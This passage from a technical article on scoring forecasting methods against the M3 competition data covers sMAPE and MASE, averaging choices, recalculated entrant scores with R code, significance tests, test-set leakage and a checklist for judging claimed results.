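| 250 | 73.7 | 2.19 |

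A forecast of the median, 100, gives the best MASE, while a forecast at either extreme gives the best sMAPE. The conflict is small even in this unusual case, and there was none in the earlier example with normally distributed logarithms.

### Reporting practice in 2026

The M competitions dropped the pair after M4. In their M5 article, Makridakis and colleagues concede that no measure is perfect and that the commentaries on earlier competitions showed how little forecasters agree on which to use. They chose RMSSE, a version of MASE that uses squared errors, partly because scaled errors probably have the best statistical properties. They also weighted each series by its recent sales in dollars. The weighting was sensible for a single retailer, but M3's series come from unrelated sources and have no common value to weight them by.

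Researchers who work with the older data still report sMAPE and MASE, and some add OWA. Häußer's 2026 study of echo state networks, for example, reports sMAPE and MASE on M4 data. Software developers also still support the method. Version 1.0.1 of *tscv*, an R package for testing forecasts, added Naive2 and M4's seasonality test.

Newer benchmarks, such as TIME, report MASE together with a probabilistic score, which rates a whole range of possible outcomes instead of a single number. One common type scores quantiles. The forecaster expects the outcome to be below the 90% quantile nine times out of ten. If the actual value is above this quantile, the penalty is 0.9 times the distance, and if it is below, 0.1 times. With a 90% quantile of 120, the penalty is 9 for an actual value of 130 and 1 for an actual value of 110. For the 50% quantile, the median, the penalty is half the absolute error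 in either direction. MASE fits well with such a score because both improve when the median forecast is more accurate.

M4 had already taken a step in this direction by also asking for 95% prediction intervals. The score for each interval was its width plus 40 times the distance by which the actual value fell outside it, with the sum divided by the MASE scale. With a scale of 10, an interval from 90 to 130 scores 4 if it contains the actual value and 24 if the actual value is 135. According to *The future of forecasting competitions*, Hyndman called this scaled score rather ad hoc and preferred to evaluate the whole forecast distribution.

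Other researchers have stopped using sMAPE, as Kolassa recommended in 2026. *Foundation or Formula?*, the TimesFM-3 study, used MAPE and MASE instead. Researchers who drop sMAPE can still compare a new method with M3's original entrants, because those forecasts are stored. Comparison is harder with later methods whose developers published only an sMAPE, without the forecasts.

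## Scoring a method on M3 and judging the result

The International Institute of Forecasters publishes the forecasts of all 24 entrants, so anyone can score a new method and the old ones with the same calculation. Changing only how the errors are averaged shifts Theta's overall sMAPE by about 0.3 points, which is as large as the gap between many published methods.

### The procedure

1. Fit the method to the training part of each series and forecast the whole test part from there. If the method has settings to tune, hold back the last h values of the training part for that purpose, then refit on the full training part.
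2. Replace negative forecasts with zero.
3. Compute sMAPE and MASE for each series, with the MASE scale taken from the training part alone.
4. Average the scores within each frequency.
5. Combine the four averages into one, weighted either by the number of series or by the number of forecasts, and state which.
6. Score the entrants' stored forecasts with the same code.

The last step is safer than reprogramming the old methods, because a copy can score worse than the original and make a new method look better by comparison. In *The Optimised Theta Method*, Fioruci, Pellegrini and colleagues (2015) built their own Naive2 and got an sMAPE of 11.07 on the quarterly series, where the original entry scored 9.95. Their copy of Theta was much closer to the original, with an overall sMAPE of 13.09.

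Step 3 also has a trap. The MASE formula given by Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019), in *N-BEATS*, takes the scale from the whole series, test part included. On the invented sales series, that lowers the scale from 5.5 to 5.375 and raises the seasonal naive forecast's MASE from 0.95 to 0.98. The difference would be larger for a series that changes more in the test part. (Their M3 results use only sMAPE, so the formula does not affect them.)

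This R code follows steps 2 to 6 for any table of forecasts laid out like the stored ones, with a row for each series and 18 columns:

```r
library(Mcomp)

score <- function(fc) {
  res <- t(sapply(seq_along(M3), function(i) {
    s <- M3[[i]]
    y <- as.numeric(s$xx)
    f <- pmax(as.numeric(fc[i, seq_along(y)]), 0)
    scale <- mean(abs(diff(as.numeric(s$x), lag = frequency(s$x))))
    c(h = length(y),
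      smape = mean(200 * abs(y - f) / (y + f)),
      mase  = mean(abs(y - f)) / scale)
  }))
  data.frame(period = sapply(M3, function(s) s$period), res)
}

theta <- score(as.matrix(M3Forecast$THETA))
aggregate(cbind(smape, mase) ~ period, theta, mean)  # by frequency
mean(theta$smape)                    # series count equally: about 12.76
weighted.mean(theta$smape, theta$h)  # forecasts count equally: about 13.05
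```

If either of the last two lines returns `NA`, some forecasts are missing.

### Scores of the entrants on three measures

Hyndman scored seven of the original entries in this way, along with three methods from his own R package. The table also has the sMAPE published in 2000:

| Method | Recalculated sMAPE | Published sMAPE | MASE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 12.76 | 13.01 | 1.39 | 17.42 |
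| ForecastPro | 13.06 | 13.19 | 1.47 | 18.00 |
| ForecastX | 13.09 | 13.49 | 1.42 | 17.35 |
| Automatic Box-Jenkins | 13.72 | 14.01 | 1.54 | 19.13 |
| Autobox2 | 13.82 | 14.41 | 1.51 | 18.23 |
| Autobox1 | 15.20 | 15.23 | 1.69 | 20.36 |
| Autobox3 | 15.46 | 15.33 | 1.57 | 19.31 |
| ETS (automatic exponential smoothing) | 13.07 | | 1.43 | 17.69 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 13.57 | | 1.45 | 18.72 |
| Hybrid (average of ETS and ARIMA) | 12.77 | | 1.40 | 17.68 |

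Theta comes first on sMAPE and MASE, but ForecastX narrowly beats it on MAPE. ForecastPro is third of the ten on sMAPE, fifth on MAPE and sixth on MASE. One likely reason is that more of its forecasts are far too high, and sMAPE, unlike MAPE, levels off as such errors grow. Autobox2 is behind the automatic Box-Jenkins entry on sMAPE but ahead of it on MAPE and MASE.

The automatic Box-Jenkins forecasts came from ForecastPro, restricted to ARIMA models. Also considering exponential smoothing improved the package's sMAPE by 0.66 points, the gap between its two entries. Autobox had three entries, so its best result is partly due to luck. Hyndman notes that competitions normally forbid multiple entries because they lead to overfitting on the test set.

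### Why Theta scores both 13.01 and 12.76

Hyndman could not explain the gap between his recalculated sMAPEs and the published ones, and he writes on his blog, Hyndsight, that no definition of sMAPE removes it. The more likely cause is that his code averages within each series and then over all series, while M3 averaged over all forecasts.

Theta's published scores by frequency, which Oreshkin and colleagues reproduce, are enough to test this. They are 16.90 for yearly data, 8.96 for quarterly, 13.85 for monthly and 4.41 for "other". If every forecast counts equally, the overall score is

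$$\frac{3870(16.90)+6048(8.96)+25704(13.85)+1392(4.41)}{37014}=13.01,$$

which is the published figure. If every series counts equally, it is

$$\frac{645(16.90)+756(8.96)+1428(13.85)+174(4.41)}{3003}=12.73.$$

The averaging accounts for slightly more than the whole gap, and leaves a difference of 0.03 in the other direction.

A later recalculation closes that as well. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, scored several of the original entries again and got slightly different results by frequency. For Theta, they have 16.97 for yearly data and 13.89 for monthly. Weighting their scores by series gives Hyndman's figures to the second decimal:

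| Method | Overall sMAPE in the 2022 study (by forecasts) | The same scores weighted by series | Hyndman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 13.05 | 12.76 | 12.76 |
| ForecastPro | 13.23 | 13.06 | 13.06 |
| Automatic Box-Jenkins | 13.99 | 13.72 | 13.72 |
| ETS | 13.34 | 13.07 | 13.07 |

Much smaller differences remain unexplained in Theta's scores, 16.90 versus 16.97 on the yearly series and 13.85 versus 13.89 on the monthly series. Makridakis and colleagues attribute such differences to the error measure, because they divide by the sum of absolute values and the 2000 article divides by the plain sum. But the two formulas differ only for negative forecasts. Naive2 should never produce one, because it multiplies positive values by positive seasonal factors, yet its monthly score also changed, from 16.91 to 16.89. Some of the data or stored forecasts may have changed slightly since 2000.

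Weighting by series increases the yearly data's share from 10% to 21%. This can lower some methods' overall scores but raise the score of a method with a yearly sMAPE above about 20, which may be why Autobox3's score rose from 15.33 to 15.46.

Comparing scores that were averaged differently can be misleading. Hyndman's hybrid and Theta tie on sMAPE when both are averaged the same way, but the hybrid's 12.77 seems comfortably better than Theta's published 13.01. For EXP, a statistical method from 2019 related to Theta, the developers had also calculated the overall score differently, so Oreshkin and colleagues recalculated it from the scores by frequency.

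Averaging over forecasts rather than over series tends to raise sMAPE, but it tends to lower MASE because it gives less weight to yearly series, which have the highest MASE scores. Fioruci and colleagues report a MASE of 2.27 for ETS, averaged over forecasts. Averaged over series, their scores give 2.41. Hyndman reports 1.43 for the same automatic procedure. His figure is lower mainly because he used the seasonal scale, while Fioruci and colleagues used the one-step scale for every series.

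### What learned models have scored

The one neural network in the original competition had an sMAPE of 14.1, between Theta's 13.0 and Naive2's 15.5. For the next two decades, most claims that machine learning produced better forecasts were based on other data, often a few series or a single one. Makridakis and colleagues began their 2018 study after failing to check such a claim. An article in *Neural Networks* had reported stock price forecasts that seemed too accurate for series that are close to random walks. Makridakis and colleagues wrote to both authors and the editor but never got the details they needed to replicate the results.

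In their own comparison, on the 1,045 monthly M3 series with more than 80 training values, they trained each learned method on one series at a time. At a horizon of 18 months, the best of these methods beat only Naive2 on sMAPE. In 2022 Makridakis and colleagues went back to these series with deep neural networks trained on all of them together:

| Method | sMAPE | MASE | Computing time (minutes) |
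|---|---|---|---|
| Naive2 | 12.71 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Bayesian neural network (best learned method of 2018) | 12.09 | 0.93 | 47 |
| ETS | 11.17 | 0.90 | 34 |
| ETS and ARIMA combined | 10.97 | 0.88 | 78 |
| DeepAR (50 recurrent networks combined) | 11.25 | 0.93 | 9,064 |
| Ensemble-DL (200 networks of four kinds combined) | 10.41 | 0.86 | 20,680 |

Ensemble-DL needed about two weeks of computing for a 5% gain over the combination of the two statistical methods. Tuning the networks took another 7,289 hours. The gain came from the longer horizons. The networks were better for months 13 to 18 (12.50 against 13.66), but the statistical combination was better for the first month ahead (7.91 against 8.55).

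Makridakis and colleagues suggest that this has more to do with the errors each method minimises than with neural networks themselves. Statistical methods are usually fitted to one-step errors, while the networks were trained to forecast all 18 months at once. To test this explanation, they fitted Holt's method, which is exponential smoothing with a trend, both ways. The version fitted to errors over 18 months was worse at short horizons and better at long ones. This supports their explanation but doesn't show how much of the networks' advantage it accounts for.

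These 1,045 series are easier than the rest of the monthly data. ETS scores 11.17 on them and 14.14 on all 1,428 monthly series. Results on the subset therefore look better than overall M3 scores and are comparable only with other results on the same subset.

The 2022 study also covered all 3,003 series. The table has its scores, with the last column calculated from the four before it:

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | All, by forecasts | All, by series |
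|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive2 | 17.88 | 9.95 | 16.89 | 6.30 | 15.46 | 14.74 |
| Theta | 16.97 | 8.96 | 13.89 | 4.41 | 13.05 | 12.76 |
| ETS and ARIMA combined | 16.49 | 9.50 | 13.83 | 4.37 | 13.04 | 12.76 |
| DOTM (a later version of Theta) | 15.94 | 9.28 | 13.74 | 4.58 | 12.90 | 12.56 |
| EXP | 16.39 | 8.98 | 13.43 | 5.46 | 12.71 | 12.48 |
| DeepAR | 15.42 | 9.00 | 13.64 | 4.13 | 12.71 | 12.30 |
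| N-BEATS | 15.93 | 8.84 | 13.11 | 4.24 | 12.37 | 12.13 |
| Ensemble-DL | 15.29 | 8.79 | 13.07 | 4.32 | 12.27 | 11.96 |

EXP and DeepAR tie when every forecast counts equally, but DeepAR leads by 0.18 points when every series counts equally, because that gives more weight to the yearly data, where DeepAR is strong.

N-BEATS, from 2019, is a deep network made of blocks. Each block forecasts the series and reconstructs what it can of its input, and the next block receives only the remainder. The final forecast is the sum of the blocks' forecasts. The score in the table is for the median forecast of many such networks. Some were trained directly on sMAPE and others on MASE or MAPE, so part of the lead over Theta on sMAPE may come from training on that measure.

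Learning from many series at once does not guarantee accurate forecasts. A single linear regression trained across the series scored 16.99, worse than Naive2, because one set of coefficients cannot fit so many different seasonal patterns. Not all the networks did well either. WaveNet, a design first used to generate speech, scored 13.96 even with 50 copies combined.

From Theta to Ensemble-DL, the best score fell by 6% in 22 years. That is a useful yardstick for newer claims. Not every newer result can be read against it, though. The longer test parts that Wolff and colleagues used in 2026 make a large difference, as the scores of automatic exponential smoothing in both studies show:

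| Exponential smoothing | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 study, original test parts | 17.0 | 9.7 | 14.1 | 4.4 |
| Wolff and colleagues, longer test parts | 19.7 | 10.1 | 16.3 | 4.3 |

Changing the task shifts the score by more than two points on yearly and monthly data, about three times the overall gap between Theta and the best networks.

### How large a difference has to be

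In *The M3 Competition*, Koning and colleagues tested whether each entrant differed significantly from the best one and from the average of all of them, allowing for the number of comparisons. They confirmed that a method's complexity was unrelated to its accuracy. But they called the organisers' claim that a combination is more accurate than the methods in it "not proven".

Their comparison with the best works on ranks. On each series, the researcher ranks the methods by sMAPE, and then averages each method's ranks over all N series. With k methods, two average ranks differ significantly if they are further apart than

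$$q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{12N}},$$

where q is a constant that grows with the number of methods. For nine methods and a 5% level it is about 4.39, so on all of M3 the ranks have to differ by 0.22. On the 174 "other" series alone, they have to differ by 0.91.

Makridakis and colleagues applied this test to nine methods in 2022. Ensemble-DL was significantly better than the other eight, and the combination of ETS and ARIMA was significantly better than either method alone. Koning and colleagues had found this kind of evidence for combining missing. Theta and N-BEATS were not among the nine, so the test does not show that Ensemble-DL beats them. Ranks also don't reflect the size of the errors. A method that is slightly better on most series and much worse on a few can have a better average rank but a larger average error.

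To compare the averages of two methods, a paired test is simpler. It takes the difference between their scores on each series and checks whether the mean difference could be zero. With the function above, this takes one line:

```r
fpro <- score(as.matrix(M3Forecast$ForecastPro))
t.test(theta$smape, fpro$smape, paired = TRUE)
```

Results from M4 suggest how large a gap between two methods must be before it is unlikely to be chance. Oreshkin and colleagues list standard errors for the difference in sMAPE between N-BEATS and Smyl's winning entry, which imply that the difference on a single series has a standard deviation of 3 to 5 points in most cases. If the standard deviation for two good methods on M3 is similar, say 4 points, the standard error of their average difference is 4/√3003 = 0.07. A gap of less than about 0.14 could easily be chance. The gap between N-BEATS and Ensemble-DL is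 0.17 when every series counts equally, which is barely outside that range.

Testing many small groups of M3 series separately makes chance findings more likely. Njimi and Mélard, in *An Empirical Comparison between Two Automatic Procedures for Time Series*, compared two automatic ARIMA programs on the 2,829 yearly, quarterly and monthly series, with a separate test for each type of series and horizon. Of about 130 tests, six had a p-value below 5%, and six or seven would be expected by chance if the programs were equally accurate. They reasonably concluded that the programs were about equally accurate overall.

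All these tests treat the series as independent and use one starting point for each. A bad year for the economy can affect hundreds of series at once, which makes the true uncertainty larger than the tests imply. One remedy is to forecast from an earlier point as well, as Makridakis and colleagues did for two consecutive test periods. The top three methods kept their order (Ensemble-DL at 12.60, DeepAR at 13.03 and the statistical combination at 13.50), but ETS fell behind two of the networks it had beaten on the original test part.

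### Whether M3 resembles other data

A significant difference between methods on M3 applies only to series like those in M3. Spiliotis, Kouloumos and colleagues (2020), in *Are forecasting competitions data representative of the reality?*, worried that researchers fit their methods to an accidental sample and ignore methods that do badly on it. They used M4 to represent real-world series, compared its properties with those of older datasets, and concluded that many popular benchmarks may not be representative.

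The conclusion depends on M4 being a fair picture of reality, and nobody drew its 100,000 series at random from all the series that people forecast. It does have a wider range than M3. The descriptive figures that Oreshkin and colleagues give for both show that M3's series are shorter and less erratic:

| Frequency | Mean length, M3 | Mean length, M4 | Erratic series, M3 | Erratic series, M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
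| Yearly | 28 | 37 | 10% | 18% |
| Quarterly | 49 | 100 | 1% | 11% |
| Monthly | 117 | 234 | 2% | 6% |

Short series favour methods with few parameters and methods that learn from other series. A model that needs a long history of each series is less likely to do well on M3 than on M4.

In their 2022 study, Makridakis and colleagues describe M3 as having "high representativeness", by which they mean that its series start at different times and have different lengths, so no single economic cycle decides the result. This is an advantage over a dataset in which every test part covers the same months. It does not extend to kinds of data that M3 lacks, such as hourly electricity demand or the sales of slow-moving parts. For those, a company learns more from testing two or three candidate methods on its own records.

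### Test values that everyone can see

The organisers withheld the test values during the competition. Every copy of the data now includes them, and this can make a new method look better than it is in several ways.

The crudest way to use the test values is to train on them. The Monash archive stores each M3 series with its test values included, so the training data for a model built on a large collection of public series may unintentionally include the values it later has to forecast. A user of a pretrained model can rule this out only if its developers list the training data and say where they cut the series. Even then, another collection in the training data might contain the same quantity under a different name, with a longer record that covers M3's test period.

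A subtler leak can occur within M3. Its series end at different dates, so the training data for one can cover years held back for testing in another. When searching for the best settings, Makridakis and colleagues let their networks use each series' starting date. A network could then, in principle, learn from one series that a recession came in a certain year and lower its forecasts for the same year in others. How much this helped, if at all, is unknown. An entrant in 1998 who treated each series separately could not have benefited from this leak.

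The most common mistake is probably tuning by hindsight, where a researcher tries several versions of a method, looks at their M3 scores and publishes the best. Suppose twenty versions are equally good and chance alone spreads their scores, with a standard deviation of 0.07. On average, the best score will be 0.13 below the mean of the twenty.

*The Optimised Theta Method* reports enough results to show how much picking the best version on M3 improves the score. The method chooses one of Theta's parameters separately for each series, by testing it on the end of the training part. Fioruci and colleagues used M3 itself to decide between eight ways of doing that test, each tried with three error measures. For two of the measures, the sixteen versions have sMAPEs from 12.85 to 13.07, with a mean of 12.95. Their implementation of the ordinary Theta method scored 13.09. The improvement is probably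 real, since all sixteen versions beat the original, but picking the best one adds 0.10 to an average gain of 0.14.

The same thing can happen with combinations. When Makridakis and colleagues combined their four kinds of network in pairs, the best of the six pairs scored 12.25, a little better than all four together. They could only identify the best pair after seeing the test scores, and they rightly kept the full combination as their main result.

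Careful researchers tune their methods on the training part of the data, as the developers of N-BEATS and Ensemble-DL did. This protects a single study from overfitting the test values, but it doesn't protect the field as a whole, because after more than 25 years anyone who designs a method for business series knows what has worked on M3. Njimi and Mélard acknowledged this hindsight when their two programs seemed to do better than the M3 entrants on yearly data: "of course, our analysis is ex post". Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) suggest new competitions as a remedy, because they reduce the advantage of methods that overfit published data. A single method can be tested in a similar way by scoring it on values recorded after its developers finished it.

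### A checklist for a claimed M3 result

1. **Does the score cover all 3,003 series?** An automatic method may fail on some. Free Range Statistics' *X13-SEATS-ARIMA as an automated forecasting tool* (2015) reports that one well-known program could not fit a model to 412 of them without manual help. Every method in the comparison should be scored on the same series.
2. **Are the horizons 6, 8, 18 and 8, all forecast from the end of the training part?** The best neural network in the study by Ahmed and co-authors had an sMAPE of 8.34, but for forecasts one month ahead. Even Theta's average falls from 13.0 to 11.5 if only the first six periods count.
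3. **Does sMAPE run from 0 to 200?** If the paper doesn't say, its score for Naive2 will tell. It should be near 15, not near 8.
4. **How did the researchers average?** Theta's sMAPE is about 13.0 by forecasts and 12.8 by series.
5. **Which scale does MASE use?** For ETS, a value near 1.4 points to the seasonal scale and one above 2 to the one-step scale.
6. **Did the benchmarks go through the same code?** Theta and Naive2 should both be there, preferably from the stored forecasts.
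7. **How many versions did the researchers try, and on which values did they choose between them?**
8. **Could the model have seen the test values?** For a pretrained model, look for a list of its training data and for results on newer series.
9. **Is the gap larger than chance would produce?** Below about 0.15 points of sMAPE, ask for a paired test.
10. **Is the gap too large?** An overall sMAPE of 9 or 10 would be a far bigger advance than all those since 2000 put together. A halved scale, an easier task or leaked test values are likelier explanations, and published forecasts would let a reader find out which.
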